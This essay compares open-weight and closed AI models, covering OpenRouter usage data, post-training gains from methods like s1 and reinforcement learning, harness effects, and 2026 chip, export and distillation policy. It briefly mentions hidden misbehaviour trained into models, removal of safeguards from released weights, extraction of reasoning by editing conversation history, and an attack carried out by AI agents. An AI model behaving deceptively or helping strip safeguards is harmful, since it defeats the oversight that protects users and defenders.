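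Counting requests instead of tokens would give a different result, because some tasks use far more tokens than others. A short question and answer might take 1,000 tokens, while an agent working through a large program might take a million because it keeps rereading the same files. Dataconomy reports that programming grew from 11% to more than half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025 and that agents now produce more than half of the output. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said that American companies use Chinese open models especially heavily for agents. Some of open models' lead in tokens may therefore come from a fairly small number of developers running very long tasks.

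OpenRouter's data probably isn't representative of how developers and end users use models, although the company's *State of AI* says it is. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models and want to switch easily. Its data also leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions, most large companies' direct contracts with closed developers, and models that people run on their own machines.

Nagle and Yue thought these omissions made their estimate conservative, since OpenRouter's users probably favored open models more than other customers did. But heavy users of open models can also go directly to a host. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March 2026. OpenRouter's 250 trillion tokens a month come to about 8 trillion a day, so most hosted use of open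 models now takes place outside OpenRouter. Its data alone cannot show whether open models have a larger or smaller share elsewhere.

### Why organisations leave open models unused

An organisation that chooses a closed model is still using AI, so the evidence on the neglect of open models is mostly about which models people use and what they pay, and much less about how many people use AI at all. Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons for the neglect but could not measure how much each contributed. An organisation is unwilling to deploy an open model only if it could run one that suits its needs but chooses not to.

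An organisation that rejects open-weight models because they aren't good enough for its work is limited by access to adequate weights rather than by willingness to deploy them. This probably explains a good part of the neglect in 2025, since use rose so much as the models improved. Quality still matters for some work. NeuronFeed reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a rating of professional tasks graded by experts, which on the usual scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. A law firm that prefers Fable for this reason is choosing sensibly. On command-line programming tasks, however, Kimi K3's model card gives it a score of 88.3, against 88.0 for Fable and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company would need some other reason to pay more for that kind of work.

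Integration costs can count as either a lack of access or a reluctance to deploy. A company that has adapted its prompts and software to one model has to test and rewrite them for another. Suppose this takes two engineers three months and costs $75,000, and the new model cuts the company's model bill by 70%. A company that spends $50,000 a year on a closed model would need more than two years to recover the cost, and both models would be obsolete by then. It lacks access to engineering cheap enough to make the switch worthwhile. A company that spends $1 million a year would recover the cost in about six weeks. If it has the engineers and knows about the saving, its failure to switch looks much more like reluctance.

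Lack of support is also mostly an access problem. An established closed developer offers a contract, someone to call when the service fails and someone to hold responsible for damage. Many hosts of open models are small companies that can't offer as much. The complaints about deployment and maintenance that SlashData reports and the flat production rate among large companies both suggest the same shortage. A large host with good contracts might solve this, but managers being more willing to deploy open models would not.

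Compliance can favour either kind of model. A bank whose rules require a supplier with certain security guarantees may not be allowed to use a small company that hosts open-weight models. This may reflect unwillingness if the bank wrote the rule itself and could safely change it, but not if the law sets the rule. Mozilla also counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical work. Organisations there may find it easier to approve a downloaded model on a local machine than a closed service in another country.

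Distrust of Chinese developers is partly justified. Running the weights on one's own computers, or with a trusted host, prevents the developer from seeing the data. Nagle and Yue met organisations that were unwilling to use the models because they believed otherwise, a mistake that better information could correct. But an organisation can't tell from a local copy what text a model learned from, or whether its developer trained it to behave badly in rare situations. A defence contractor could reasonably refuse a Chinese model on those grounds. It would then be limited by access as well as willingness, because the best open models are Chinese and it would have to choose among weaker ones.

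The remaining reasons are habit and caution. Nagle and Yue compare the preference for well-known AI companies with the old saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. A manager who chooses OpenAI and gets poor results can blame OpenAI, while one who chose an unfamiliar model may have to take the blame personally. This is the clearest case of unwillingness, because the organisation has the means to switch and the manager may know that the cheaper model is better. Other customers haven't noticed that a better model exists, which is easy to miss when the leading models change every few months. They lack information more than willingness, and some would switch if a colleague showed them the prices.

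## How much more released models could do

An organisation that runs an open-weight model may get much less from it than it is capable of. If insight limits progress, applying better ideas to existing models should bring large gains without another frontier-scale training run. If access is the limit, those gains should be small or soon run out.

### What a cheap improvement is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found a way to put a number on these gains. They looked at changes that people make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a search engine or showing it a few solved examples. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge quiz aren't comparable, so they converted both into training compute:

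1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score on a benchmark.
2. Make the change and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would have been needed to reach the new score through training alone.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is a 2021 experiment with two sizes of GPT-3 on school mathematics problems. Researchers fine-tuned a copy of the smaller, 6-billion-parameter model as a verifier, which estimated how likely a solution was to be correct. The small model then generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier selected the one it rated highest. This method beat the 175-billion-parameter model, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so it improved results by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the verifier took only about 0.05%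 of the compute used to train the small model.

However, the small model saves computing only in training. Writing and judging 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much computing as writing one, and the large model takes about 26 times as much to run as the small one. Each answer from the small model therefore needed nearly eight times as much computing as an answer from the large one. This makes sense for someone with a few hard questions and no means of training a bigger model, but not for a company with millions of customers.

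Sometimes Davidson and colleagues had no larger model that matched the improved one, so they interpolated. In one case, 200 times more compute raised a score by 20 points, and a better way of training the judge raised it by 8 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better training was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more compute.

Most of the changes that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase, usually for under 1% of the cost of the original training. These figures overstate the typical gain, because they often come from the benchmarks on which a change helped most. One model that had learned to use tools improved on factual questions as much as if it had been trained with more than 20 times the compute, but it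 didn't improve on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The measure is also unreliable when extra training barely raises a score, because any improvement then looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. A combination of changes was worth 1.2 million times more compute on a set of mathematics problems, according to one fitted formula. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

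Developers now build many of the 2023 improvements into their models before release, so others can no longer add those gains afterward. Developers of closed models can also use published techniques as easily as anyone else, so a technique may improve every model without helping open-weight models catch up.

### A thousand examples

In *s1*, the best-known experiment of this kind on open weights, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 26.7% to 50%. Then, at answering time, their software replaced the stop marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, which often led it to recheck its work and correct a mistake. That brought the score to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

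The competition has only 30 problems, so the whole improvement was from 8 correct answers to 17, and "Wait" accounted for two of them.

Much of the insight was in choosing the examples. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions, removed those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and picked a thousand from 50 subject areas, favouring questions that needed long reasoning. Training on a thousand questions picked at random scored only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 scored 53.3%, which was one more correct answer than training on the chosen thousand, but it took 394 hours of chip time instead of 7.

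They think the model had already learned to reason from its original training text, and that the examples only activated the ability. That can't be the full explanation, because more examples can improve the model further. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model of the same size, using 800,000 examples, the model scored 72.6%. The thousand examples alone produced about half of that improvement.

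The experiment also depended on access to a stronger model, since the worked reasoning came from Google's closed Gemini. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a better version, s1.1, that used reasoning from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 instead. By then, both the model being trained and the model supplying the reasoning could be open-weight, though DeepSeek had first had to pay to develop R1.

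### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If 1,000 examples can draw out this much, the far larger reinforcement learning runs behind reasoning models might also be drawing out abilities the base model already has. In that case, a released base model (one that hasn't yet had this training) contains a lot of unused ability, but its original training limits what anyone can get out of it. If reinforcement learning instead adds abilities, it can raise that limit.

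Researchers on both sides use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. When k, the number of attempts, is large, the measure shows whether a model can solve a problem at all rather than how reliably.

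In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

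To see how that can happen, suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving it at least once is 96% for the base model and only 50% for the trained one. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas distillation can teach it new ones.

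Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if another model judged that the reasoning was also correct. On that measure, the trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

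Luck probably explains some of the base models' success but not all of it. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems from a school set and 5 of 6 from AIME. They also found the pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues used a model with only 8 billion parameters as their judge, but they checked its reliability by hand.

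A base model and its trained version can differ very little in the tokens they choose. On 120 AIME problems, a small Qwen base model scored 10.0% and its trained version 19.3%. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%. Starting the base model's answers with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, was enough to produce roughly a third of the full gain.

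But the base model could not have made the other choices itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's own top-ranked tokens wherever the two models disagreed, the score was only 14.7%. Their method shows where the improvement comes from, but it doesn't remove the need for training, because the trained model has to run alongside the base model at every step.

The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is stronger when models use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that need two searches, where the second depends on what the first finds. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the base model solved 77 and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, gaining five and losing one. Such a small difference could easily be chance, and on mathematics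 problems, which the training had not covered, each model solved three that the other missed. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because a third version, fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions, solved only 73. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned version missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned version solved. *KARL* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning improved a search agent at every number of attempts, including on questions it had never solved before.

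In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that what reinforcement learning can add depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning makes it succeed more often. If it can do every step but never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so, provided the model succeeds by chance often enough to earn a reward. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first.

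The second case is harder than it sounds because DeepSeek's GRPO only scores attempts against one another, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 16. In Qu's experiments on artificial tasks, some small models that could do every step reliably did not improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the steps fixed this. Similarly, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of a model's ability raised the model's score even when it was allowed 256 attempts.

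People with good ideas can therefore get a lot more from a released model on problems it already solves occasionally. For problems far beyond it, they need a stronger teacher or additional basic training, both of which depend on access.

### Changing the harness, changing the model

People can also improve a model's results without changing its weights by improving its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions for multi-step work. Physicists at CERN have tested how much the harness matters. Since February 2026, the team that runs computing for the CMS experiment has used an assistant called Archi, which searches the team's documents and tickets and can query its live systems. In *Archi*, Lugato, Lavezzo and colleagues (2026) had experts rate answers to 63 real questions from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them.

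| Model | Harness | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One search, then an answer | 2.45 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Agent that can search repeatedly | 3.74 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | The same agent, with live data | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | The same agent, with live data | 4.16 |

Letting the open-weight model search repeatedly instead of once raised its rating by 1.29 points. Replacing it with GPT-5.5, a much stronger closed model, added another 0.37. For this job, an organisation with a poor harness would do better to improve the harness than to buy access to GPT-5.5. However, a single search is a weak starting point. Once the team had built a decent agent, adding live data barely changed the average rating, and improving the model was more useful.

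A harness can also understate what a model can do. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* reran a benchmark that gave agents at most 70 messages to write a rule for detecting an intrusion. An agent that ran out of messages scored zero, even for stages it had finished. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out on 12 of 50 tasks. With a higher limit it ran out on none, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. Turning on reasoning mode raised the score of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B from 0.39 to 0.52.

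With the harness fixed and the higher limit in place, the 26 models scored between 0.27 and 0.74, so the choice of model could still matter far more than either setting. But a small open-weight model, GLM-5.3-flash, got the top score in a run that cost $2, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 in a run that cost $50. The order at the top is unreliable, since another run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70. The test also did not include Claude Fable. Still, an organisation that needed this particular job done would have gained little from access to the closed models in the test.

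Sometimes agents need both a good model and a good harness. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated an imaginary alien patient. One agent could see the symptoms, the other had the treatment instructions, and every character they sent used up time. Agents running on GPT-5.4 and two Claude models invented compact languages that people couldn't read, but only when they could discuss their performance between rounds. Agents running on two older open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, did not invent a language even with those discussions.

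Weaker models could, however, learn an invented language by watching others use it, much as open-weight developers built reasoning models after OpenAI did. A model may be too weak to come up with an idea but good enough to use it once another model has.

A good harness may also explain why a model with lower scores can be more useful. Cloutier and colleagues credit much of Anthropic's commercial success to Claude Code, its programming harness, and describe OpenAI's equivalent in late 2025 as comparatively crude. OpenAI's models had higher benchmark scores at the time.

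### Products and research built on released weights

Companies can build products by training a released model further. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it did not have to train a large model from scratch. It needed only the skill and computing power for the later stages of training.

Some research can only be done with a model's weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a closed service can change without notice. Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%, and no one can recheck the GPT-3.5 scores because those versions are no longer available. A closed service may also add hidden instructions, filters or a search tool, so researchers cannot tell whether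 a result came from the model or from these additions. Outsiders also need the weights for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.

Interpretability researchers have used open weights to study the reinforcement learning dispute. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. Short training mostly changed how the model laid out its answers, though longer training could add modest improvements in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

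AI agents can also come up with ideas for improving released models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents proposed data and training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help.

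The contest may not have been entirely fair to the researchers, who had to propose a method in a single attempt. The agents also had benchmarks that measured exactly what they were trying to fix, which many research problems lack. Still, the result weakens the distinction between insight and access. If agents can find better methods than experienced people, a laboratory can get some of its insight from computing power and a strong model.

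### The results of autumn 2026

None of these improvements to released models compares with what unreleased models did in the autumn of 2026. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them with very little human guidance.

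Anthropic's internal models produced similar advances. One proved false two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened its proof. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results in lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Record described the papers in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

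OpenAI's results came mostly from asking a stronger model once. If the main thing missing had been clever use, one would expect such results to come from elaborate systems built around models that everyone already had. The results are therefore good evidence that, for mathematicians outside the company, access to the model mattered more than knowing how to prompt it.

The result is much weaker evidence about what limited OpenAI. The model may have been stronger because of more chips, better data or a new training idea, and its results don't show which. A single prompt also takes little human effort but may have led to a lot of computing, since a model can reason for hours after one request or make many attempts in parallel.

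A better test would be to give the same 4,000 problems to the best open-weight model, with as good a harness as anyone can build and thousands of attempts at each. A model with one chance in 1,000 of proving a theorem would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts. Because a computer can check formal proofs, it could pick out the rare success from the failures. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with formal proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). If the open-weight model solved many of the 372 problems this way, mathematicians would have lacked a good harness or the computing power for all those attempts, but if it solved almost none, they would have needed a stronger model.

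## What each view implies for restricting access

Developers and governments can restrict access to AI by keeping methods or weights secret, limiting who gets chips, stopping rivals from training on a model's answers, or leaving dangerous material out of its training data. If insight is scarce, secrecy should achieve little once a developer has shown that something works. If computing power is scarce, chip controls should delay those who can't get chips. If the main limit is willingness to use existing AI, restrictions will hardly affect the frontier and will mostly change who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it.

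Cottier's findings on GPT-3 favour restraint, since a lack of compute was the main obstacle for developers trying to match the model, and publicity was what most encouraged them. EleutherAI concluded the opposite because it thought others would copy GPT-3 anyway, so an open version would do little extra harm and would help safety researchers.

### Keeping methods and weights secret

DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI released o1, even though OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret. This gives a rough idea of how long secrecy about methods can delay a competitor. DeepSeek would have needed some of that time even with full instructions, so the secrecy delayed it by less than 130 days. A developer that wanted a longer delay would have to keep the model itself secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. The developer could not earn anything from the model during that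 time, which is hard to accept when a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Withholding weights is more effective, because most people who would download a model could never train one. But it works only until someone else publishes an equivalent model, which has recently taken months. Whether one developer withholds its weights therefore matters much less than whether every developer near the frontier does.

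The Chinese government may soon have a large influence on access to open-weight models. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed requiring export licences for the weights of some large models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the rule would cover a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, but Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models exceeded the parameter threshold.

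The draft exempts technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish large models before the rule is final. Moonshot released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the ministry was still taking comments, but may well have planned that date anyway. The controls were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). If the ministry adopts them and then refuses licences, people outside China will lose their main source of large new open-weight models, whatever the United States does.

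### The American dispute over Kimi K3

American officials had considered acting against Chinese developers well before Kimi K3. In 2025 a government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026).

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable and of using Nvidia chips that American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. CyberScoop noted that Kratsios did not say how the government knew about the distillation. Kratsios also defended "legitimate" distillation, which developers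 use to make smaller models, and objected only to covert, industrial-scale copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such copying, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports.

Accounts differ on how close the administration came to banning Chinese models. RedMonk writes that officials floated banning American companies from using them. But Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* cites a Politico report that senior officials discussed the issue without seriously considering an outright ban.

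On July 22 the Little Tech Association, a trade group, sent the administration a letter opposing restrictions, backed by 179 start-ups and founders. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would make "hundreds of companies" shut down at once. On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies published a second letter, warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it a day later. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

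Anthropic signed neither letter. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that it had called for tighter export controls in mid-July. Anthropic sells closed models, so a ban on Chinese models would probably bring it customers, though it has long said that its main concern is safety. The signatories had commercial interests too. Thorbecke points out in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* that open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and give Microsoft, Amazon and Google models to host on their cloud services.

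In August the White House settled on a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It left the question of Chinese models unresolved. As of mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

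Congress has since focused on the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A provision in the Senate's defence bill would do much the same for the Defense Department. On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report that recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. These measures would not stop an ordinary American company from downloading a Chinese model.

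Even the Entity List might achieve less than its supporters hope. Z.ai is already on it but has kept publishing weights, and Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's models to fight off the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. A ban on American use would also leave the weights available to attackers abroad. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. A ban would mainly hurt those customers, who would have to pay more or settle for weaker models, and help closed developers, who would gain some of their business.

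### The case for openness

The need for independence from suppliers became much more concrete in June 2026. On June 12, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreigner could use either model. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the department made exceptions for some trusted partners two weeks later, and general access to Fable returned on July 1. A French hospital that had built a service on Fable would have had no say in these decisions. If it had been running an open-weight model on its own machines, the service would have continued.

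For start-ups, the most important argument for open weights is competition. Closed American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, Uren notes, and a company can adapt an open model in ways that a closed developer doesn't offer. It can also switch hosts while keeping the same weights, which makes it harder to lock in. Researchers need weights that don't change or disappear for interpretability work and exact replication.

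The signatories of the July 24 letter argued that openness also helps security, since "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe". Closed models can be stolen, and outsiders may not be able to tell when one fails. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Hugging Face, in defending itself against OpenAI's agents, first tried Fable 5, whose guardrails failed to identify the company as the victim. Restrictions meant to stop attackers can therefore block defenders, who are usually the ones following the rules.

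Chinese models create a different kind of dependence. The House committees compare them to the cheap telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE that American carriers bought for years, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Downloaded weights keep working whatever their developer does, so the comparison fits future versions better, since Chinese developers might keep those closed or license them on worse terms. Uren finds the committees "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks but strongly supports their proposal to build competitive American open-weight models. Such models would preserve most of the benefits of openness and remove the dependence on China, but they would not reduce misuse, because anyone could download them too.

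### Controlling chips

The United States loosened its chip rules on paper before tightening them. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, that none had shipped by then, and that Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Some Chinese developers instead rented restricted chips in overseas data centres.

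A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit for each data centre, or group of linked ones, is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless an American company is receiving them.

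The limit is low enough to slow a large training run. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would take just over two years to complete 2 × 10^25 operations, the size of the largest Chinese training runs. A developer could rent up to the limit at each of several unconnected sites, which might be enough to serve customers but would be awkward for training one large model.

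VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) provides the best evidence so far of the rule's effect. Z.ai had been expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

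Both accounts are anonymous and mostly about the future. The rule is also unlikely to be the whole reason for GLM-5.5's delay, because it took effect in the month the model was due, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission. But the effect predicted for Moonshot would be large. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, Moonshot's best model would trail the frontier by three more months on average if the interval between releases grew from six months to twelve.

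How much time chip controls buy depends on whether they reduce a follower's supply once or keep it growing more slowly. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of how followers catch up, that everyone's effective compute grows by a factor of 12 a year. Halving a follower's chips then adds

ln 2 / ln 12 = 0.28 years

to its lag, or a little over three months, and the lag stops growing there. If the controls instead reduce the follower's growth from a factor of 12 to a factor of 8, it falls another two months behind every year. These growth rates are only illustrative, but a ban that can keep up with new chips and new loopholes is clearly worth more than a single cut.

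People who think insight is scarce will point out that followers can respond with better ideas. Moonshot estimated that its improvements to K3 cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5, enough to make up for losing 60% of its chips. But the leaders can also use published improvements, so such improvements alone do not close the gap.

The controls may also speed up China's own chip industry. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could eventually leave Chinese developers less exposed to such restrictions. The controls do not slow the leading American developers, so a government that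 wanted to slow AI in general would have to limit its own companies' access to chips too.

### Policing distillation

Distillation takes place on the closed developers' own services, so they can act against it without waiting for a law. In October 2026 Anthropic described new measures to detect bulk extraction, charge suspected offenders even for requests that return nothing useful, and stop users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic said these measures had cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that they cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate customers.

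American security agencies want other companies to do the same. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of making distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies advise companies to share intelligence and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing why.

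Cutting extracted text by 90% would not necessarily cut what followers gain from it by 90%. If distillation reduces the compute they need by a factor of three, as in the same illustration, losing it completely would add about five months to the lag. If it is mostly a convenient way to start reinforcement learning, the setback would be shorter. Chan expects these measures to take effect sooner than limits on rented chips, because distillation helps with the later stages of training and so with the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on rented chips would do more harm to the large training runs behind the flagships.

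Events in the next few months may not show which restriction matters more. Anthropic's measures and the chip rule came within about two months of each other, so either could explain a slow Chinese release in early 2027.

### Why misuse changes the question

How far a follower is behind matters in a commercial race, but the risk of misuse depends on what its model can do, and a model that is months behind may still be good enough to attack a bank. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That developer competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's cyber index also shows a lag of well under a year.

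Criminals are already using open-weight models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These cases show that open models are useful to attackers, but we can't tell from them how many of the attacks would have failed without the models.

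The developer of a closed model can respond to abuse by banning accounts, adding filters or withdrawing the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of these things to copies that other people hold, and the House committees say that attackers can strip out a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This makes waiting more valuable, because a developer that discovers a serious danger after publishing cannot undo the release, while one that waits three months and finds no serious danger has only delayed the benefits to users by three months. But waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to test the model or strengthen defences, and if nobody else publishes an equivalent first.

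The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. If an open model matched it after five months, organisations that had fixed their software by then were safer, while those that had not tried, or could not get access, gained little from the delay. Willingness to deploy therefore matters for safety as well as for business. Open-weight developers can also give defenders time. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

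### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also reduce a model's ability to help people cause harm before publishing its weights, for example by leaving material about attacks out of the training text. According to Ding and Anderson, Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to help with cyberattacks before releasing it.

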